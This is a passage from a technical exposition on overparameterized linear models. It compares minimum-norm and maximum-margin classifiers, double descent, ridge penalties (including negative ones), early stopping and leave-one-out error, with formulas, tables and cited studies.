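The minimum-norm and maximum-margin classifiers nearly coincide at a much smaller p than exact coincidence requires. Hsu and colleagues quote a formula by Buhot and Gordon for the share of samples that are support vectors when p is a fixed multiple of n. At p = 10n this share is 99.8%, so about two samples in a thousand lie beyond the margin.

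Unequal variances reduce the effective number of features. For independent features, Hsu and colleagues' condition for every training point to be a support vector is that the effective ranks of the full set, R₀ and r₀, are much larger than n and n · log n respectively. In their example with 32 training points and more than 32,000 waves as features, all 32 points are support vectors when the features' scales fall slowly, but only 18 are when the scales fall steeply.

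The arrangement that makes exact regression fits harmless therefore tends to make the two classifiers differ. In the earlier example with 100 samples, ten directions of variance 1 and 10,000 of variance 0.001, r₀ is only 20. If the label is the sign of one strong feature, then by a rough calculation the output from the other samples is above 1 for about one sample in six.

The minimum-norm and maximum-margin classifiers also differ when the classes are far apart. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) studies two Gaussian clusters and proves that the classifiers agree when p > 10n log n + n − 1 and the cluster means satisfy a further condition. In its simulations, a larger share of the training points were support vectors when the means were closer to zero.

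### Test error near the threshold

Researchers had seen the two rules behave differently near p = n before the term "double descent" existed. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces this difference through the physics and pattern-recognition literature. In 1989, Vallet and colleagues found the peak in experiments on artificial data with a classifier fitted by the pseudo-inverse. In 1990, Opper and colleagues derived the peak mathematically and found none for the "perceptron of maximal stability", a close relative of the SVM. In 2000, Robert Duin published curves from real data in which the pseudo-inverse classifier peaked and the linear SVM did not.

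These researchers saw the peak as a fault to fix. Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989), in *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, linked it to the spread of the eigenvalues of the training data's covariance matrix and proposed two remedies. Skurichina and Duin (1999), in *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features*, found that adding noise features lowers the error when n is close to p. In today's terms, the added features moved the model from the peak into the second descent.

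The formulas from regression show why the peak occurs even when every label is correct. Suppose the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the label is the sign of w*ᵀx. The best linear prediction of the label accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of its variance. The remaining 36% acts like noise in the targets, and the pseudo-inverse magnifies it. With α = n/p, the squared cosine of the angle between the fitted and true weights tends to

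2α(1 − α)/(π − 2α) for α < 1, and 2/(2 + (π − 2)/(α − 1)) for α > 1.

The share of misclassified inputs is that angle divided by π.

Montanari and colleagues (2019), Deng and colleagues (2019) and Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020) calculated such large-size curves for the SVM when all features have the same variance. With correct labels, the calculation reduces to one condition. A classifier with weights of length 1 and cosine R to the true weights can have margin κ if

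α · E[max(κ − R|u| − √(1 − R²) · z, 0)²] ≤ 1 − R²,

where u and z are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The maximum-margin classifier has the R that allows the largest κ. Solving this numerically gives the last column of the table.

| Samples per feature, n/p | Error, pseudo-inverse | Error, maximum margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| 0.9 | 38.1% | 27.6% |
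| 1 | 50.0% | 26.6% |
| 2 | 20.6% | 18.9% |

The pseudo-inverse classifier does no better than chance at p = n, while the maximum-margin classifier improves steadily with more data. At p = n, only one weight vector fits the labels exactly, and its norm is usually very large. The margin conditions can be met with a much smaller norm. The choice between the two classifiers matters little when p is far from n.

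Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning*, separated the causes of the peak by adding unlabelled inputs. They used two Gaussian classes with 50 features and 20 labelled samples, and used the unlabelled inputs only to improve the estimate of the covariance matrix. The error rose towards the peak faster than when they added labelled samples. Labels always helped, but the error rose because the method inverted a matrix with a growing number of small, poorly estimated eigenvalues. When they added labelled samples but kept the number of eigenvectors fixed, the error tended to fall.

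Logistic regression has a different threshold from least squares: the point at which the data become separable. Before that point, the loss has a finite minimizer. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) recount in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* that the estimation error grows with p until this minimizer disappears. Beyond the threshold, gradient descent tends to the maximum-margin direction. The change comes at p = n/2 for random labels and earlier for informative ones. Lyu and colleagues give an example that is separable with 10,000 samples and only 4,000 features. We should therefore not expect the curves for the two losses to turn at the same p.

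### Why classification can succeed where regression fails

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, explain the difference with two quantities. Suppose the true value is one feature with variance 1. *Survival*, S, is the weight that the fit gives this feature, relative to its true weight. *Contamination*, C, is the standard deviation of everything that the other features add to the output on a new input. For Gaussian features,

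excess squared error = (1 − S)² + C²,

classification error = 1/2 − arctan(S/C)/π.

Regression needs S close to 1 and C close to 0. Classification only needs C to be small compared with S, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the sign of any prediction.

The next table shows the effect in the example with ten strong and 10,000 weak directions. As before, it assumes that the strong directions are evenly sampled and the weak ones act like a ridge penalty. The true value depends on only one strong direction. The regression is fitted to the values and the classifier to their signs.

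| Variance of each weak direction | Signal kept in regression | Excess squared error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.84 | 30% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.26 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 0.01 | 8% |

Predicting zero gives an excess squared error of 1. At a weak variance of 0.1, the regression has therefore learned very little, but the classifier is right 70% of the time. At 0.01, the regression still fails to explain a quarter of the variance, while the classifier is almost as accurate as in the last row.

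Muthukumar and colleagues prove that, as n grows, classification error can vanish even when regression does no better than predicting zero. They take p = nᵐ features, of which nʳ are strong and together account for a share n^(−q) of the total variance. The true value depends only on strong features. Regression error vanishes if q is below 1 − r, and otherwise tends to the error of predicting zero. Classification error vanishes up to q = 1 − r + (m − 1)/2 and tends to 50% beyond that. With m = 1.5 and r = 0.5, regression fails above q = 0.5 and classification only above 0.75. A larger m widens the range of q in which only classification succeeds, because adding weak features reduces the contamination.

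In simulations with 529 samples and 12,167 features, the two classifiers had very similar error curves throughout, even though all samples became support vectors only around q = 0.7. Hsu and colleagues later proved that the SVM's error also vanishes wherever the minimum-norm classifier's does.

A wide margin doesn't show which case applies. Once every sample is a support vector, error bounds based on the number of support vectors are 100%, and those based on the margin are no lower than a fixed constant. Muthukumar and colleagues found that adding Gaussian features of equal variance widened the margin while the test error rose.

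Combining data sources can also affect classification and regression differently. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, compare minimum-norm fits on each of two related blocks of features with a fit on both together. In one construction, each block alone fails at both tasks, and combining them makes classification succeed but not regression. In another, each block alone succeeds at both tasks, and combining them makes only regression fail. A modeller who adds a block of features should therefore test it on the task the model will be used for.

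### Recovering numerical values from labels

Shrinkage that leaves classification accurate prevents a model trained on labels from predicting the underlying values. In *Task Shift*, LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar (2025) study minimum-norm fits to the signs of true values that depend on only a few of many Gaussian features. Even under the most favourable conditions, the fitted weights have the wrong scale unless the true values have a standard deviation of √(2/π), or about 0.80. More labels can't correct this because the signs contain no information about scale.

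LaBonte and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the variances, if only t features matter, they are the ones with the t largest fitted weights. An ordinary regression on those features can then recover the true weights exactly from only t noiseless numerical measurements. With m noisy measurements, its error is of order t/m. This can work even when the original fit predicts neither values nor classes well. It relies on the signal being sparse in the features as given, so it doesn't apply when many features each carry a little of the signal.

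### How rare good exact classifiers are

Both rules select unusually good classifiers from the set of those with zero training error. In *How abundant are good interpolators*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) calculate the test error of a classifier drawn at random from this set, for two Gaussian clusters and for a logistic model, when p is a large multiple of n. All but an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers in the set have nearly the same test error. Gradient descent on the logistic loss finds a classifier with lower test error than this over a wide range of settings.

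Suppose the cluster centres lie at distance 2 from the origin, each feature has variance 1 within a cluster, and there are 100 features per training sample. For a classifier chosen at random from those that fit the training data exactly, the equations give a cosine of about 0.016 with the best direction and an error of 49%. The minimum-norm classifier has a cosine of about 0.20 and an error of 35%, while the best possible error is 2.3%. If α = n/p is the ratio of samples to features, the random classifier's cosine shrinks in proportion to α and the minimum-norm classifier's only in proportion to √α, so the selection rule matters more as features are added.

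Theisen and colleagues (2021) had earlier concluded that good exact classifiers are abundant. Chen and El Alaoui trace the disagreement to an assumption in the 2021 analysis that holds only if the distance between the clusters grows with the number of features. When the clusters are that far apart, most exact classifiers are good and the choice of rule matters less.

### Wrong labels and unequal classes

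Both rules fit every training label, including the wrong ones. In Muthukumar and colleagues' model this does limited damage, because flipping a share ν of the labels multiplies the survival by 1 − 2ν. With 10% of labels wrong, the fit keeps 80% of the signal it would otherwise keep, and the test error still tends to zero in the same range of q.

Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, show that maximum-margin classifiers can tolerate wrong labels under much weaker assumptions than in earlier work. They study two clusters and require the features to have only a few finite moments, instead of Gaussian-like tails. The samples may also differ in length, as long as they are nearly perpendicular once the cluster centre is subtracted. However, their condition requires a larger p. With four finite moments and features of equal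 variance, p has to exceed a constant times n², compared with order n · log n for the two rules to agree on light-tailed features.

Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, analyse the minimum-norm fit to two clusters. When the labels are correct and the clusters are far enough apart, the fit approximates the best classifier along the strong directions, where it corrects for their different variances. When some labels are flipped, the fit must use other directions to separate the mislabelled samples from their own cluster. In this case, once the clusters are a certain distance apart, the performance guarantee stops improving and depends only on the feature variances. The conditions for harmless overfitting are then the same as in regression. They have no matching upper limit on performance with flipped labels, so the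 fit may do better than guaranteed.

When two classes differ in size, exact fitting harms the smaller one more. Lyu and colleagues compared the SVM's outputs on training and test data for two Gaussian clusters, with 15% of samples in the smaller class. Each class's test outputs follow a Gaussian curve. Its training outputs follow the same curve, except that every output short of the margin moves up to it. More than half of the smaller class's curve lies short of the margin, so its test accuracy is far below its perfect training accuracy. The minimum-norm fit is the extreme case, since it puts every training output exactly at 1 or −1.

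Lyu and colleagues found this pattern in SVMs trained on gene-expression data and on features that frozen networks extracted from photographs and film reviews. They show that setting margins by class size is crucial for limiting the smaller class's loss of accuracy. Overall accuracy can hide the problem, so a modeller should report the error for each class.

### Which rule to use

The maximum-margin classifier is safer when p is within a small factor of n, because it avoids the peak in test error. It can also be used when the data are separable but p is below n, where generally no exact fit to the labels exists. It has the advantage whenever many samples lie far on the correct side of the boundary, because least squares adjusts the fit partly to lower their outputs.

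When p is many times n and the data's variance is not concentrated in a few directions, the minimum-norm and maximum-margin classifiers are nearly the same. The pseudo-inverse is then the practical choice because it requires solving only one linear system, whereas gradient descent on the logistic loss may still be far from its limit after millions of steps. With a = K⁻¹y, the two classifiers agree exactly if no product yᵢaᵢ is negative. Otherwise, an SVM solver gives the maximum-margin classifier, and the two can be compared on a validation set. Muthukumar and colleagues cite two large comparisons on real data that found little difference between squared loss and the usual classification losses. One used regularised linear and kernel methods, and the other used neural networks, where squared loss did slightly better on most tasks.

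Numerical predictions require a fit to numerical targets. When the classes are unequal, the margins need adjusting whichever rule one starts from. If many labels are wrong and p is only moderately larger than n, switching from one exact rule to the other doesn't remove the main source of error, because both fit the wrong labels.

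## Deciding whether to stop short of an exact fit

A ridge penalty or early stopping leaves some of the noise in the training targets unfitted, but it also leaves the training error above zero and adds a setting to choose. Near the threshold p = n, this usually lowers the test error a great deal. Far from the threshold it may change little, and in some problems the minimum-norm solution already shrinks the weights too much with no penalty at all.

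### Three filters on the singular values

The pseudo-inverse fit has weight uₖᵀy/sₖ along direction vₖ. Ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent keep only a fraction of that weight, which depends on the singular value s:

- pseudo-inverse: 1
- ridge with penalty λ: s²/(s² + λ)
- gradient descent from zero, after t steps of size η: 1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ

When s is small, ridge keeps about s²/λ and gradient descent about ηts². The two filters therefore behave alike when λ = 1/(ηt).

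Suppose X has singular values of 10 and 0.1, the true weight along each direction is 1, and the noise variance is 1. The table compares the pseudo-inverse with ridge at λ = 1 and with 200 gradient steps of size 0.005. The errors are for new inputs with uncorrelated features of variance 1.

| Method | Kept at s = 10 | Kept at s = 0.1 | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
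| Pseudo-inverse | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100.01 | 100.01 |
| Ridge | 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Early stopping | 100% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The pseudo-inverse multiplies the noise along the second direction by 10, which adds 100 to the squared error. Ridge and gradient descent nearly ignore that direction. However small a direction's singular value is, the direction can add at most σ²/(4λ) to the fitted noise with ridge and at most σ²ηt with gradient descent, so a singular value close to zero can no longer cause a peak.

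Ridge also shrinks the signal in the weak direction. If the true weight there were 20 instead of 1, ridge with λ = 1 would lose 392 units of squared signal to avoid 100 units of noise. The right penalty therefore depends on how much signal the weak directions carry.

### The best penalty for features of equal variance

For independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the best penalty has a simple formula. Such features have no preferred direction, so each of the p singular directions carries r²/p of the signal on average, including those with s = 0. The average ridge error along a direction with singular value s is

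(λ²r²/p + σ²s²)/(s² + λ)²,

and its derivative with respect to λ is

2s²(λr²/p − σ²)/(s² + λ)³.

If s is positive, this is negative when λ is below σ²p/r² and positive when λ is above it. The best penalty is therefore the same for every direction:

λ = σ²p/r².

The best penalty doesn't depend on the number of samples. At this penalty, the remaining error along each direction is σ²/(s² + λ), where s is the singular value of X in that direction, so the error shrinks as s grows. Adding a sample never lowers any singular value, so it never raises the total error. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) use this argument in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* to prove that the expected test error of optimally tuned ridge never rises with more samples. The result holds for any n and p, and also for any fixed penalty above the best one.

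For large n and p, the total excess error at the best penalty is close to

σ² · [√((n − p + λ)² + 4pλ) − (n − p + λ)]/(2λ).

The next table applies this to the earlier case where more data increased test error, with p = 1,000, r² = 1 and σ = 0.1. The best penalty is 10.

| Training samples | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 900 | 0.191 | 0.155 |
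| 990 | 1.110 | 0.100 |
| 1,054 | 0.189 | 0.073 |
| 2,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 |

The penalty matters greatly between 900 and 1,054 samples and hardly at all at 500 or 2,000.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a matching result for model size, using a model fitted to p random projections of a larger set of D independent features. As in the weak-features model, the effective noise variance is σ² + r²(1 − p/D). The best penalty is this variance divided by r²/D, the signal in each included direction. In the weak-features example with 40 samples, D = 100, r² = 1 and no noise, the best penalty is 100 − p. With this penalty, the excess error falls steadily by the large-size formula, from 0.94 at p = 20 to 0.87 at p = 42, 0.80 at p = 60 and 0.60 at p = 100. Without a penalty, the same four models have excess errors of 1.64, 23.80, 1.44 and 0.60. The last model omits no features and has no noise to fit,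 so its best penalty is zero and the minimum-norm fit is the best ridge fit.

The proofs assume that all features have equal variance. For Gaussian features of unequal variance, Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that the test error of tuned ridge regression still never rises as samples are added. In one simulation, 15 features had variance 10, another 15 had variance 1, and nearly all the signal lay in the second group. Test error without a penalty peaked at both 15 and 30 samples, while test error with a tuned penalty fell throughout. Unlike in the equal-variance case, the best penalty changed with the number of samples.

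They also found a counterexample with non-Gaussian features. With probability 0.98 a sample is (1, 0) with target 1, and otherwise it is (0, 1) with a target of 20 or −20 at random. The first feature needs little shrinkage and the second needs a lot, but the same penalty applies to both. Going from one sample to two raises the best achievable error from below 8.157 to above 8.179, an increase of about 0.3%.

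A well-chosen penalty also mostly prevented the peak on real images. Nakkiran and colleagues fitted random ReLU features to clothing photographs from Fashion-MNIST, and the best penalty prevented the peak whether they varied the number of samples or the number of features. In five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, test error fell mostly steadily with width when weight decay was tuned at each width, but no single value was best at every width. A penalty tuned at one model size can therefore leave a peak at another.

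### When the best penalty is zero or negative

On some data sets the best ridge penalty is zero or even negative, although the formula σ²p/r² is positive whenever there is noise. This happens because many weak directions together already act like a ridge penalty. In the earlier example with 100 samples, ten strong directions and 10,000 weak ones of variance 0.001, this implicit penalty is about 10. If the strong directions need less shrinkage than it provides, a negative λ can cancel part of it.

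The fit is then w = Xᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y with λ below zero. The filter s²/(s² + λ) exceeds 1, so the fit overshoots the training targets instead of falling short of them. How much this helps depends on the noise. By the same rough calculation as before, with all the signal in the strong directions:

- If r² = σ², the best penalty is positive, at about 5.
- If r² = 5σ², a penalty of −2.5 lowers the excess error only from 0.133σ² to 0.127σ².
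- If r² = 100σ², a penalty of −6 lowers it from 0.93σ² to about 0.3σ².

In this example, λ must stay above about −8 because the smallest eigenvalue of K is about 8. As λ approaches −8, the smallest eigenvalue of K + λI approaches zero, and the fit magnifies noise just as it does at p = n.

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez reported in 2020 that a negative penalty can work best on real data, as *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) recounts. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) derives the effect from an exact formula for the test error of large models. Tsigler and Bartlett proved that negative penalties can beat the minimum-norm fit in some high-dimensional problems with little noise.

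Unequal feature variances alone don't make a negative penalty useful. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, show that if the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the positive penalty λ = σ²p/r² minimises the average test error whatever the feature variances. A negative penalty can help only if the true weights tend to be larger along the high-variance directions. Exact fitting also does the least harm in that case, so a best penalty at or below zero suggests that the minimum-norm fit is already reasonable.

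### Early stopping for squared error

Early stopping has a longer history in this setting than the term "double descent". Bös and Opper, in *Dynamics of Training* (1996), calculated the training and test error of a linear model after every step of gradient descent from zero. A "teacher" model, which could be nonlinear, supplied the targets. Let α = n/p, let r² be the strength of the linear part of the target and let σ² be the variance of the rest. They use half the squared error, so doubling their result for unlimited training gives a test error of

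r²(1 − α) + σ²/(1 − α) for α < 1, and σ²α/(α − 1) for α > 1.

This is the double-descent formula of Hastie and colleagues with the irreducible noise added, 23 years earlier.

Bös and Opper mainly studied when to stop training. In a simulation with 300 samples and 200 features, the test error fell at first and then rose while the training error kept falling. Near n = p, the number of steps needed to approach the minimum training error grew without limit, but the number needed to reach the lowest test error rose only slightly. Early stopping therefore saves the most computation there, and full training also harms test error the most there. With many samples per feature, two steps of a well-chosen size matched the leading term of the fully trained model's error.

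Ali and colleagues compared early stopping with ridge, taking infinitesimal steps and matching the two methods by λ = 1/(ηt). With x = ηts², ridge misses a fraction 1/(1 + x) of the signal along a direction, and gradient descent misses e⁻ˣ, which is never larger. Gradient descent keeps at most 1.2985 times as much noise as ridge does. Squaring this factor gives 1.69, so the squared error of gradient descent is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every stopping time.

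The bound holds for any feature matrix and any true weights if the error is the squared distance from the true weights or the squared error at the training inputs. For new inputs from a distribution with unequal variances, Ali and colleagues prove it only for the error averaged over true weights with random directions. If early stopping and ridge are both tuned to minimize this average error, early stopping's error is between 1 and 1.22 times ridge's. It can't be lower than ridge's because optimally tuned ridge is the best possible predictor when the weights and noise are Gaussian. In a simulation with 500 samples and 1,000 features, the two minimum errors differed by 0.4%.

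Gradient descent can also cause a smaller peak of its own. Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues, in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021), studied noiseless targets, for which a fully specified pseudo-inverse fit has no peak. Their bound on the test error after t steps contains the factor (1 − ηsₘᵢₙ²)²ᵗ, where sₘᵢₙ is the smallest non-zero singular value of X and η is the step size, scaled to match. This factor is largest near p = n, where descent along the weakest direction takes longest. They conclude that when there is no noise, optimisation alone explains double descent, and that noise makes the peak larger.

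Kuzborskij and colleagues expect early stopping to reduce the peak, but the noiseless peak exists because training stopped too soon, so reducing it requires more training. With features of equal variance and a start at zero, the noiseless peak also can't exceed the error of predicting zero, because the error along each direction never exceeds the signal in that direction. A peak far above that level must come from noise or from signal that the features can't represent.

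Kuzborskij and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The test error had a small peak near 1,000 hidden units. The smallest eigenvalue of the hidden features' covariance matrix dipped at the same width, even though training changed those features.

### What it means for early stopping to dominate ridge

In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to true weights that need not point in a random direction. They say in their subtitle that implicit regularisation "dominates" explicit regularisation, meaning that gradient descent with a suitable stopping time has an excess error at most a constant factor larger than that of ridge on every problem in a given class, and smaller by a power of n on some problems.

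The definition allows gradient descent to be worse than ridge on a particular data set. The constant may exceed 1.69, and it depends on the tails of the features and on an upper bound on the signal-to-noise ratio. The class contains correctly specified linear models whose features are independent and light-tailed along their principal directions. The comparison includes only ridge penalties of zero or more, so the result does not establish whether early stopping also matches ridge with a negative penalty.

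Early stopping's advantage over ridge comes from the strong directions. A ridge penalty large enough to suppress noise in the weak directions also shrinks the strong ones, by a fraction λ/(s² + λ). Gradient descent shrinks the strong directions by only about exp(−ηts²), which falls much faster as s grows. Suppose the ith feature variance is 1/i² and the signal along direction i falls roughly as i⁻⁹. The error of gradient descent then falls at least as fast as n^(−8/9), while on some such problems the error of ridge falls no faster than n^(−4/5), even with the best penalty. If the constants were equal, ridge's error at a million samples would be about 3.4 times as large.

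Ridge and early stopping both have the minimum-norm fit as an end point, ridge at λ = 0 and early stopping after unlimited training. With the best possible settings, they therefore can't do worse than the minimum-norm fit. The domination result doesn't show that they do better.

Wu and colleagues also construct a problem where all three methods have higher error than one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each sample once. One direction has variance n^(−0.9) and carries all the signal, with strength 1 in the predictions. At least n² weak directions have a total variance of about 1, so they act as a penalty of about 1. The squared singular value of the strong direction is about n^(0.1), so the minimum-norm fit misses a fraction 1/(1 + n^(0.1)) of the signal. Its excess error falls only as n^(−0.2), even without noise, and stopping early or adding a positive penalty doesn't improve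 this rate. One-pass descent has error of order log(n)/n.

This separation appears only at around 10³⁰ samples, when one-pass descent overtakes the minimum-norm fit. With the theorem's step sizes and a million noiseless samples, one-pass descent would still have an excess error of at least 0.75, compared with about 0.04 for the minimum-norm fit. The example shows that gradient descent isn't always the better method in theory, but it gives no practical reason to avoid the minimum-norm fit. For feature variances that fall quickly and smoothly, Wu and colleagues prove that early-stopped gradient descent dominates one-pass descent too.

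### Early stopping for classifiers

Exact fitting can also distort a classifier's predicted probabilities. On separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps increasing the norm of the weights, so the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 even where the classes overlap. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analyze Gaussian features with labels drawn from a logistic model. They prove that with more features than samples, the expected logistic loss on new data grows without limit during training, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities stays above a positive constant. With the best stopping time, both the logistic loss and the probabilities approach their ideal values as the number of samples grows.

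The class predictions can also be less accurate. The same paper proves a lower bound on the error of every linear classifier with zero training errors, including the maximum-margin classifier and the minimum-norm fit to labels of ±1. When the true rule depends on few directions and the number of directions with non-zero variance is of order n · log n, the share of inputs these classifiers misclassify exceeds the lowest achievable share by at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Halving this bound from its value at 1,000 samples would take 10¹² samples. Under weak conditions, early-stopped descent needs only polynomially many samples to reach a given accuracy.

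Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) obtain a similar bound in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* for two overlapping Gaussian clusters in which a share ν of labels may be wrong. When p is much larger than n, every linear classifier that fits the training labels exactly has excess error at least of order (1 − 2ν)n/p, whichever directions carry the signal. If p grows as n · log n, this is of order 1/log n. Early-stopped gradient descent does much better when the feature variances fall quickly. For variances of the form 1/i², its excess error falls as n^(−2/3), and no method can achieve a faster rate over all cluster positions of bounded size.

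The n/p in this bound has the same form as the lower limit on fitted noise in regression, and a larger p helps in both cases. If p is of order n², the bound is only of order 1/n and no longer rules out a good exact classifier. These results are therefore a reason to avoid exact classification when p is moderately larger than n, but not for every p.

In simulations by Buna and colleagues with 972 samples, 3,888 features and 10% of labels wrong, the error on new inputs first fell and then rose as descent approached an exact fit. The stopping times in both papers depend on unknown quantities. Buna and colleagues, for instance, stop once the weight vector is four times as long as the ideal one. In practice, choosing when to stop therefore requires a validation set. Where validation loss and error rate disagree, the loss is the better criterion if the model has to output probabilities, and the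 error rate is better if only the predicted class matters.

An explicit penalty on the logistic loss is a close substitute for early stopping. Wu and colleagues (2025) prove that for any smooth convex loss, the weights from the two methods, matched as before, point in directions at most 45 degrees apart, and their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, found much closer agreement in experiments with linear, logistic and Poisson regression, both below and above the threshold.

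### A leave-one-out error for the exact fit

Leave-one-out error estimates the test error of an exact fit without a separate validation set. It is the squared error on each sample when the model is fitted to all the others, averaged over the samples. For the minimum-norm fit without an intercept, one matrix inverse gives the held-out errors for all n samples.

Let K₋ᵢ be the matrix K without row and column i, and let k hold the inner products of sample i with the other samples. The fit to the other samples predicts kᵀK₋ᵢ⁻¹y₋ᵢ for sample i. By the formula for the inverse of a matrix in blocks, the off-diagonal entries in row i of K⁻¹ are −(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ · kᵀK₋ᵢ⁻¹. Multiplying that row by y gives

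(K⁻¹y)ᵢ = (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ · (yᵢ − kᵀK₋ᵢ⁻¹y₋ᵢ).

The leave-one-out residual of sample i is therefore (K⁻¹y)ᵢ/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. For a non-zero penalty, K + λI replaces K and the argument is unchanged.

The earlier samples (1, 0) and (1.5, 1.32), both with label 1, provide a check. The leave-one-out residual of the second is −0.287/0.574 = −0.5. This matches a direct calculation, since fitting the first sample alone gives an output of 1.5 at the second, and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. For labels of ±1, sample i counts as a leave-one-out mistake when yᵢ times its leave-one-out residual is 1 or more.

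The formula fails for centred data because K then has no inverse and leaving out a sample changes the means. One can add a column of ones to X instead of centring, or recompute the means and refit for each subset.

### Choosing the penalty in practice

The following procedure treats the exact fit as one candidate among several.

1. **Set aside a final test set** before scaling features or choosing anything else. Keep copies of the same record, or samples from the same person, on one side of the split.
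2. **Choose the range of penalties from the eigenvalues of K.** A penalty far below the smallest eigenvalue changes almost nothing, and one far above the largest shrinks all predictions towards zero. Search on a logarithmic scale between these extremes.
3. **Include λ = 0.** If the leave-one-out error is still falling there, try negative values that stay well above minus the smallest eigenvalue.
4. **Compute the leave-one-out error for every candidate.** One eigendecomposition of K serves all penalties. For early stopping, use a validation set and record its error during training.
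5. **Repeat the search for each set of features and each scaling,** since the best penalty changes with both.

Cross-validation can mislead near p = n because it fits each model to fewer samples. With 1,000 samples and 1,010 independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the fitted noise of the exact fit averages 111σ². Five-fold cross-validation understates this at about 3.8σ², because each model is fitted to only 800 samples and is well away from the threshold. With 800 features, cross-validation overstates the fitted noise instead. The full fit averages only 4σ², but each fold's model is exactly at the threshold, where the average is infinite.

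Leave-one-out reduces the sample size by only one, but very close to the threshold even that small change matters. It underestimates the average fitted noise by about half at p = n + 2 and by about a tenth at p = n + 10. The calculation is therefore worth repeating with a few different sample sizes, checking the smallest singular value of X each time. If the error of the exact fit jumps while the error with a small positive penalty stays steady, the penalty is the safer choice, even if the two have similar leave-one-out errors at the original n.

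When the error is nearly flat between a penalty of zero and the best penalty, the minimum-norm fit is almost as accurate and needs no tuning. The lowest error found in a search is usually too optimistic, because the search favors candidates that did well by chance, and this bias grows with the number of candidates. The final test set gives an unbiased estimate only if it plays no part in the choice, so it should be used once, after the features, scaling and penalty are fixed.
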